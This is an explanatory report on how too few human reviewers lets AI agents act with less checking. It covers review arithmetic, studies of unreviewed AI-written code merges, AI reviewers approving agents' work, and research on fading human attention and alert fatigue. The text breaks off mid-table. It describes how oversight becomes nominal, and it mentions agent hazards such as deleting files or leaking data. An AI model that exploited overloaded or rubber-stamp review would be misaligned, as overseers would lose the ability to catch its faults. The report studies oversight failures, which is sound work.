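# How a shortage of human reviewers expands the autonomy of AI agents

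## How can a shortage of reviewers change what an AI agent is allowed to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little or no instruction between steps. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the tests and proposes a finished change. An agent's autonomy is the range of actions it can complete without a person approving them first. An agent that may read any file but must ask before deleting one has less autonomy than an agent that may also delete files without asking.

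Organisations usually keep people in a position to check what agents do, since a wrong action can be expensive or impossible to undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments among the hazards, and note that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of steps an agent might take. So people have to check the work as it happens or soon after, but agents can produce work much faster than people can read it. At the AI company Anthropic, daily merged code changes rose from roughly 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Lee's *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (2026). When reviewers fall behind, an organisation may let its agents continue with less checking. It is plausible that a shortage of reviewers expands autonomy in this way, often without anyone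 announcing it, but harder to establish that it does.

### Where people review an agent

The earliest chance to review comes before the agent acts. Many agents show a permission prompt, which halts the agent until the user approves or refuses one action. Users can also set limits in advance, such as a list of files the agent must never delete. People can also review finished work before accepting it. In software, this usually means reviewing a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. Finally, people can review work already in use by reading logs or checking a sample. A review that late can lead to a repair and show how often the agent errs, but it cannot stop the action. An agent therefore already has autonomy over any work that people check only afterwards.

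Developers seem to rely heavily on checking the finished result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the three researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed plans with the agent and reviewed its output, and they talked most about reviewing output. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick, so the pattern may not hold for agents that run for hours.

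*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, while a consultant only gives feedback as the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can watch the agent and press an emergency stop. An agent could run at any of these levels with the same model and tools, and Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability.

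That is right as far as design goes. But their definition concerns how far an agent is designed to run without its user, and workload can change how far it runs in practice, even if the design stays the same. If an agent asks for approval and its user approves everything after a glance, the user is in practice an observer who has to click a button, although the design treats them as an approver. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about approvers.

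### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is real when the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to catch and stop bad actions, and does so at a measurable rate. This catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops. If the procedure includes a review that would rarely catch or stop a bad action, the oversight is nominal.

Regulators make a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific about automated decisions that significantly affect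 people. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a trained person with authority to change the decision must consider the relevant data for every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. However, the ICO's list of requirements doesn't include a minimum error-detection rate, so a reviewer could meet every requirement and still miss most errors.

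Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO also spoke with 30 employers about their use of software that scores job applicants, according to Chambers in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most thought their hiring managers made the decisions and the scores only helped. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrated on the candidates marked green, looked at some of the ambers, and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. Although a human clicked the button, the ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

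The ICO's findings are good evidence that oversight can exist in name only without the organisation knowing it. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a reviewer shortage. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they guarded against over-reliance when they had many applications, but it did not compare them with employers who had few applications and plenty of time. Scoring tools are also much simpler than AI agents.

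### The arithmetic of review

Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period. It limits how many items people can check and how carefully, and when reviewers use all of their time the relation is exact:

> items arriving × share reviewed × minutes per review = reviewers × minutes each has

Suppose ten reviewers each have 60 minutes a day, which is enough to give 40 changes 15 minutes each. If 54 changes arrive each day, the reviewers can read all of them for about 11 minutes each, or keep to 15 minutes and review only 40 (74%). If the remaining 14 join a backlog each day, it reaches 70 changes after a five-day week, which would take the whole team nearly two days of review time to clear. To give every change 15 minutes without a backlog, the organisation would need 13.5 reviewers.

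*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the same constraint as an inequality, in which the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Above that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less scrutiny, and if the excess persists, review continues in name only. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but evidence is needed to establish what an organisation does when it reaches the limit.

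When reviewers let some changes through unread, missed faults can grow faster than the number of changes. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault and a 15-minute review catches 70% of the faults. With 40 changes a day, all reviewed, four are faulty on average, and reviewers catch 2.8 and miss 1.2. If volume rises to 54 changes a day, and reviewers read 40 picked at random and let the rest through, 5.4 are faulty on average. Reviewers still catch 2.8, so 2.6 get through. Volume has risen by 35%, and missed faults have more than doubled. A manager who counts only the faults that reviewers catch would see no change. Naito makes this point more generally, writing that institutions observe and respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume.

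### Six responses, and which of them widen autonomy

An organisation with 54 changes and time for 40 has six basic responses, which it can mix.

| Response | In the example | Effect on the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 changes a day join the backlog | None: nothing goes ahead unreviewed |
| Hire | 13.5 reviewers instead of 10 | None |
| Limit the inflow | 14 changes a day never enter review | None, or less work for the agent |
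| Review faster | 11 minutes per change instead of 15 | Wider if reviewers catch less, though the rule stays the same |
| Review fewer | 14 changes a day go ahead unread | Wider for those 14 |
| Use a machine reviewer | A machine rules on 14 changes a day | Wider wherever no person decides after the machine |

People may review the same 40 changes whether the other 14 are held, turned away, let through without human review or given to a machine to review. Only the last two options add to what the agent can complete on its own.

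Waiting for review appears to be common. Developers with AI tools write much more code than their peers, but little of the extra code reaches users because of human-led steps, according to research that Eastwood summarises in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Hiring more reviewers leaves the agent's autonomy unchanged, but it costs money and may not keep up for long. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Another option is to limit the inflow, and Naito cites the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month. Software teams can similarly refuse to review changes that arrive without test output and a statement of their purpose, as Osmani (2026) recommends in *Agentic Code Review*.

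Teams can review fewer items in an orderly way, through triage or sampling. Triage sorts items by risk so that people review only some of them, and sampling checks a chosen fraction to estimate the quality of all. The chief executive of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that the company lets most of its own low-risk changes ship with no human review. The company openly acknowledges this increase in autonomy.

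How much a machine reviewer expands an agent's autonomy depends on who makes the final decision. Osmani has coding agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes on the safe-looking ones and much longer on the dangerous ones, and makes every merge decision himself. This leaves autonomy roughly unchanged, provided the few minutes are enough. If the machine's approval is final, one AI system acts on another's approval alone. Many organisations have people check what the machine flags, which catches false positives (harmless items wrongly flagged) but not the faults the machine misses.

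### Why faster review counts as wider autonomy

The effect of faster review is hard to see because the formal process stays the same. The rule still requires a person to approve every change, and the records show that a person approved all 54. The agent still gains autonomy if reviewers approve changes without deciding whether they should be accepted. The best evidence that hurry has this effect comes from patent review.

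Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million applications that the US Patent Office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Each time examiners move up a pay grade, they get 10 to 15% less time per application. To separate the effect of having less time from the effect of being promoted, the study followed the same examiners through their promotions, controlled for years of experience, and used other promotions that didn't change examination time as a comparison. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to prepare. As their time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents also looked weaker, because their inventors less often won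 protection from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

Patent examiners applied the same law before and after promotion, but an examiner who cannot set out a reason for rejection must grant the patent, so lost time led to more approvals, not just more random errors in both directions. Code review has a similar tilt in practice, because a reviewer who objects has to find and explain a fault, while one who approves only has to click. In the ICO's recruitment case, rejecting was easier, and the hurried manager rejected. Haste seems to favour whichever outcome takes the reviewer the least effort, and for someone overseeing an agent this is usually to let it proceed. The size of the patent effect can't be assumed to hold for code review, where the work and the incentives are different.

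Faster review is not necessarily worse, because a reviewer with smaller changes or better tools may learn as much in 11 minutes as in 15. In the worked example, a hurried review of all 54 changes catches more faults than a careful review of 40 if the hurried reviewer catches more than 52% of the faults. To keep missed faults at the original 1.2 a day, however, the hurried reviewer would have to catch 78%, compared with the 70% caught in 15-minute reviews.

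Developers described shortcuts to Dhanorkar and colleagues that make such an improvement look unlikely. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed, and trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Understanding the intent may be enough for a minor change, so these answers do not prove that the reviews are nominal, but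 they do show that a high rate of manual review is poor evidence that the reviews are real.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that a shortage of review capacity leads organisations to give agents more autonomy than they otherwise would, and that this change is often undeclared. "Undeclared" means that practice changes while the written rule does not, or that nobody with authority over the rule decided on the change.

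*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor JumpCloud. In six months, the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25%, while the share allowing such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. These organisations could state their own rules, so the expansion of autonomy appears to be stated policy, but the percentages don't show whether a shortage of reviewers caused it.

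Osmani offers a case that seems to fit both parts. The analytics firm Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes the rise to reviewers being unable to keep pace, and says "nobody chose it". That may well be so, but a record of merges cannot show whether a team had agreed to stop reviewing its trivial changes, as CodeRabbit did. The figure is also a relative increase, so it does not show how common unreviewed merges were at the start. Osmani acknowledges that Faros sells to this market.

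Some findings would count against the claim that a shortage of reviewers causes teams to give agents more autonomy. It would count against the claim if teams with reviewers to spare expanded autonomy just as fast as teams without, if the expansion began before any review queue formed (for instance, when a better model was released), or if short-handed organisations mostly waited, hired or limited the work coming in for review. If teams that gained reviewers did not go back to fuller review, that would be weaker evidence against the claim, because they might keep reviewing less out of habit.

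Cost is the explanation most easily confused with a shortage of reviewers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine agents' main attraction, that they work on their own. A company that thinks review is a waste of money will not hire reviewers, and from outside it will look like a company that can't find enough of them. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the company wanted more review than it could get.

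Strong evidence against the second part would be a dated decision, such as a revised policy or a changed setting with a named person responsible, made before practice shifted or at the same time. It would also count against this part if managers could state what share of the work their people review, and for how long. Many probably cannot, since 24% of the respondents in Kerner's report said that their organisations track no code review metrics at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded oversight can go unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through. But the lack of an announcement is not enough to prove the claim, since every gap in the files would then confirm it. Proof would require cases in which someone measured the reviewing before and after, and found that it had changed while the rule had not.

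## Has AI-written code outrun the people who review it?

Code review is well suited to such before-and-after measurements because platforms like GitHub record when a developer opens a pull request, who comments on it, who approves it and when it merges (joins the main code). Several research groups have used these records to follow firms from before their developers had AI tools until well after. They agree that the supply of code has grown faster than the supply of reviewing, but their evidence differs on how reviewers responded. In some of the records, reviewers take longer and comment more, and in others, more code merges without anyone looking at it. An agent gains autonomy when its code merges unread but not when it waits longer for review, so the overall effect depends heavily on how common each response is.

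### Firms before and after they adopted agents

The largest comparison of firms is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' activity. The records combine data from GitHub, calendars and Jira, a tool in which teams list their tasks and close each one when the work goes into use. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes the effects of fixed differences between firms and of anything that affected all firms equally at the same time.

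The comparison is fair only if, without agents, adopters would have followed the same path as other firms. Chen and Stratton think this plausible, because security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes delay the purchase by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But if firms tended to reorganise their reviewing in the month they bought agents, the design could not separate the effects of the two changes. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject, but it checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

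The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also notes, and runs from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its estimates of what changed after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
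| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Jira tasks resolved | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

In the August version, Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

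Two days before publishing these numbers, Woodruff had argued that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper and now thinks that the typical firm "responds by reading harder". The finding that review got slower looks secure, but it is less clear that anyone read harder. Records of this kind show when events such as the first comment and the approval happened, so the "active review" period probably includes many hours in which nobody was reading.

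The labour estimates are closer to a measure of effort. If review labour rose by 43.4% while pull requests rose by 35.7%, each pull request got about 6% more labour. But the average pull request was also about 6% longer, since lines of code rose slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so labour per line hardly changed. This comparison is rough because each estimate has its own margin of error, but it suggests that reviewers put about the same effort into each line as the amount of code grew. Of the six responses described earlier, these firms waited, and they did something close to hiring by moving people's time from coding to review.

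The extra comments are some evidence of closer reading, though some may have come from AI tools. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, and that humans still made most of the comments. The flat count of bug reports is also somewhat reassuring. Reviewers may have caught the additional faults, but it's also possible that much of the additional code never reached users. A count of bug reports can also miss serious outages, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on incidents. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-generated code. That engineer's company responded by requiring senior approval for all such code, so its agents had less autonomy than before.

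People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, which would explain why a firm with plenty of engineers can still have a long review queue. The percentage shows that firms rarely ask other engineers to review code, but it does not prove that those engineers would review it badly.

### Why a flood of code becomes a trickle of releases

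If people are still holding code back, the growth in code should be smaller at stages closer to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that Eastwood summarised, tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

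The estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level, commits (small saved changes) to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, and the number of projects touched to 1.5 times. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose to only 1.3 times the earlier level.

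To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues modelled software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The key number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, producers would raise the ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

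A single stage with equal weights on the two inputs shows how tight this constraint is. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, which gives:

> output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If one unit of code and one unit of human effort produce one unit of output, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that extra code can add. Doubling both the code and the effort doubles the output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but there is a ceiling with any weights. The way to raise it is to add human effort or to make the stage need less of it, for example by dropping review.

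The estimate is weaker evidence about review than it may seem, because Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of shrinkage and did not time any reviewers. Testing, planning and deciding what to release also take human effort, and agents may write more lines than a job needs. Releases are also a coarse measure, because one release can contain any number of pull requests. With pull requests at 2.5 times their old level and releases at 1.3 times, each release could contain much more unread code than before. The study is good evidence that human work still limits what gets shipped, but it does not show how carefully people check that code.

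### One company in which review slowed down and was skipped

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, and by April 2026 it had roughly reached the target.

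By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

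Converting the shares into numbers of pull requests makes the change clearer. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, which split roughly as follows:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People at this company reviewed far more pull requests than before. They commented on about two-thirds more, and approved nearly three times as many without comment. But the number that went in without human review rose about ninefold, so they made up a growing share of the code.

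Waits for proper review grew longer. Among pull requests that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests rose through 2025 and then fell in early 2026. He and colleagues found that it fell because more pull requests were bypassing substantive human review, while that review remained slow.

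It is harder to say whether the company decided on this. Late in the period it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which somebody must have set up, but He and colleagues describe no decision that reviewers should comment less often. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. The company's target was based on merges, so all this would have counted as success. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the load found twice as many changes that needed no comment.

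The company's quality measures did not get worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages and slow damage to the code. The study therefore shows that oversight decreased, but not that the decrease did harm. It also covers only one company, which pushed unusually hard to use AI, and without a comparison company it can't establish how much of the change the reviewer shortage caused. Capable AI reviewers became available during the same months and could have displaced some human review even without a shortage.

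### Signs of skipped review elsewhere

The 31.3% rise in merges without review, which Osmani cited, comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*. Faros used records from more than 4,000 teams to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed over the two years of data could look like an effect of AI. Faros also left out measures that had no statistically significant link to AI use.

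Even if the 31.3% is accurate, it is ambiguous. Suppose that 20 of every 100 merges had no review at the start. Faros found that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges per developer, there would now be about 26 in 116, or 23%. If it refers to their share of all merges, the share would now be 26%. Either way, a larger share of merges would go unreviewed, though the increase would be smaller than "31% more" may suggest. Faros also found that the median review time had risen fivefold, so its customers, like the company that He and colleagues studied, seem to have had both slower reviews and more skipped reviews.

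Faros sells analytics and benefits from reports of a crisis in engineering, so its starkest results call for caution. For example, it found a 54% rise in bugs per developer, where Chen and Stratton found no significant change. Jellyfish sells to the same kind of customer, so the difference probably comes more from method than from the type of firm. Unlike Faros, Chen and Stratton could subtract whatever was happening at firms without agents.

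Public code seems at first to provide much stronger evidence that people skip reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and only reviews by AI agents for another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded review by a person.

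In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, about 70% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, compared with 69% of the people's. He and colleagues found something similar inside their company, where AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. In both settings, light review seems to have been the general practice for people and agents alike. An agent still benefits from light review, and benefits more the more code it writes.

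In these mixed projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Counting every human comment as oversight would therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

A pull request with no recorded review may still have had human oversight, and Duma and colleagues warn that review records are hard to interpret as a measure of it. A project's owner may ask an agent for a change, read it on their own screen and merge it without leaving any record of the review. Other pull requests without a review may have been ignored rather than merged. That seems quite likely given the findings of a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers did not reject AI-written pull requests as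 such, but were inclined to defer or refuse those that arrived without a rationale, evidence of testing or a person answerable for them. Such a refusal limits how much AI-written code enters a project and gives the agent no autonomy, yet it may appear in the data as a pull request with no review.

Salesforce, which makes business software, reported that its own engineers were skipping review in a less obvious way. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, says that the volume of code rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review took longer from one quarter to the next, as it did at Chen and Stratton's firms. But on the largest pull requests, which should have needed the most time, review time levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with these changes.

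That reading is plausible, and it describes a case in which the procedure stays the same but the required review becomes nominal. A very large pull request might instead consist mostly of repetitive generated files that a competent reviewer can get through quickly. Appajodu and Boyapati give no review times or count of missed faults, and they were introducing a tool that Salesforce built to fix the problem. The tool groups related changes and flags risky ones, and is meant to leave the judgement to a person.

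In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey mentioned earlier, which the publisher LeadDev carried out in 2026, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, Kerner reports. Review had become slower since the arrival of AI tools, according to 38%, while 25% said it had become faster, though the question could not show whether faster reviews came from better tools or less reading. Most respondents (68%) said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects might reach. Reviewers in that position can't reliably save their time for the changes that matter. CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it benefits from the belief that human reviewers are overwhelmed, though the finding that 82% reported mostly manual review does little to support its case for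 AI review.

### How far review became slower, and how far it was skipped

Much of the disagreement arises because the measures include different pull requests. Time to approval is measured only for pull requests that someone approved. If a team reviews half of its changes with great care and merges the rest unread, its average time to approval will rise even though nobody read the other half. Public projects show the same split. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is compatible with most agents' pull requests getting no recorded human review, because the analysis could include only those that someone reviewed.

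The populations differ too. A firm that pays to have its engineering measured has managers who attend to review, and usually has a second engineer who can do it. A public project may have only one maintainer and no one else to review the code, so its lack of recorded review may predate AI agents by years. Duma and colleagues compared authors in one period and did not follow the same projects over time, so their 84% can't show that review declined.

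There is good evidence that review became slower. Chen and Stratton found a slowdown using a comparison group, and Faros, Salesforce, and He and colleagues all found one without a comparison group. The evidence that review became stricter is thinner. Comments and revisions increased at Chen and Stratton's firms, but the labour per line of code seems to have stayed about level, and nobody measured the share of faults that reviewers caught. It is safer to say that review at the average firm in that study became slower and stayed about as careful as before.

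At one company, the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% as the load per reviewer doubled, as the claim about reviewer shortages predicts. There is weaker evidence of a rise in skipped review among Faros's customers. But the firms Chen and Stratton studied faced the same kind of pressure, and on average they put more labour into review. A shortage evidently does not force an organisation to let its agents go unchecked, at least while it has coding time to reassign.

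How long firms will keep doing this is uncertain. The company that He and colleagues studied let its queues lengthen before it let much of its code bypass them, and some firms with long queues today may later do the same. They will certainly be under pressure to do so. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding has. A company could pursue the larger increase by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tools, or by approving more code unread. Either would shorten the time to approval, and Woodruff observes that they would look the same on a dashboard.

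## What happens to people's attention when they must check too much?

A dashboard that records review time cannot show how much the reviewer noticed. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied attention for decades, mostly in people who watch screens, search X-rays or respond to alerts. Their work points to four separate effects: attention fades over a long watch, people miss rare faults more often than common ones, they learn to ignore alerts that are mostly false, and they defer to a machine's suggestions. A shortage of reviewers can mean longer watches and more alerts for each person. But a reviewer with plenty of time can still miss rare faults or defer to the machine, so a review can become nominal even without a shortage.

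### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

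Mackworth's participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling people in advance when to be especially alert had no effect.

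Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments and discusses three possible causes. The watcher may get worse at telling a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. Mackworth found that interruptions and feedback could reduce or remove the decline.

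These results apply better to someone watching an agent work live than to someone reviewing its code afterwards, because the pointer's skip is over in a second, while a pull request stays on the screen as long as the reviewer wants. In some complex monitoring tasks, performance also declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. The findings about pace matter more for a busy reviewer. When events came faster, people detected signals more slowly and less accurately, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same.

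### People miss rare faults more often

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Targets are even rarer in North American breast cancer screening, which finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

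Part of the explanation may be that people adjust to what they expect. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such tasks, separates a searcher's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart targets and non-targets look on average, in standard deviations. The criterion is how target-like something must look before the searcher reports it. If the evidence from both follows bell curves of equal width, a searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion this far above the average non-target:

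> criterion = d′/2 + ln(non-targets ÷ targets) / d′

With a d′ of 3 and equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the criterion is 1.5 and the searcher misses 7% of the targets, as Wolfe's participants did. If only 1% of the items are targets, the criterion rises to about 3.03 and the searcher misses 51%, despite being just as able to tell targets from non-targets. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but for someone overseeing an agent, missing a database deletion is much worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

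Searchers may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of common targets with feedback, which work much like planted test items, helped people find more of the rare targets, and they also caused more false alarms. Hiring reviewers gives an organisation extra time and a second person to check, so if the laboratory result carries over to reviewing agents, hiring will not fix this problem by itself.

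### Alert fatigue in clinics

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant. When the danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this a primary driver of alert fatigue.

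Some of the best measurements come from medicine, because prescribing software logs each alert and the response to it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The software showed them about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

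Clinicians who saw more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more. The rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians' numbers of patients and visits made no measurable difference. Clinicians also did not seem to tire of a reminder just because it had been in use for a while. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season.

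A staff shortage alone does not easily explain these findings, because the clinicians' responses varied with the number and quality of the alerts at each visit, and employing more clinicians would not have changed either. However, Ancker and colleagues could not measure time pressure, and a clinician with fewer patients may still have been rushed with each one.

### When ignoring an alert is the right decision

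Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that software at two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medications, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts. These rates alone don't show whether oversight failed, because a doctor who overrides a useless alert has made the correct decision. Someone has to examine the overrides themselves to find out.

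*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises results from intensive care. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

| Alerts | Overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | Implied share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
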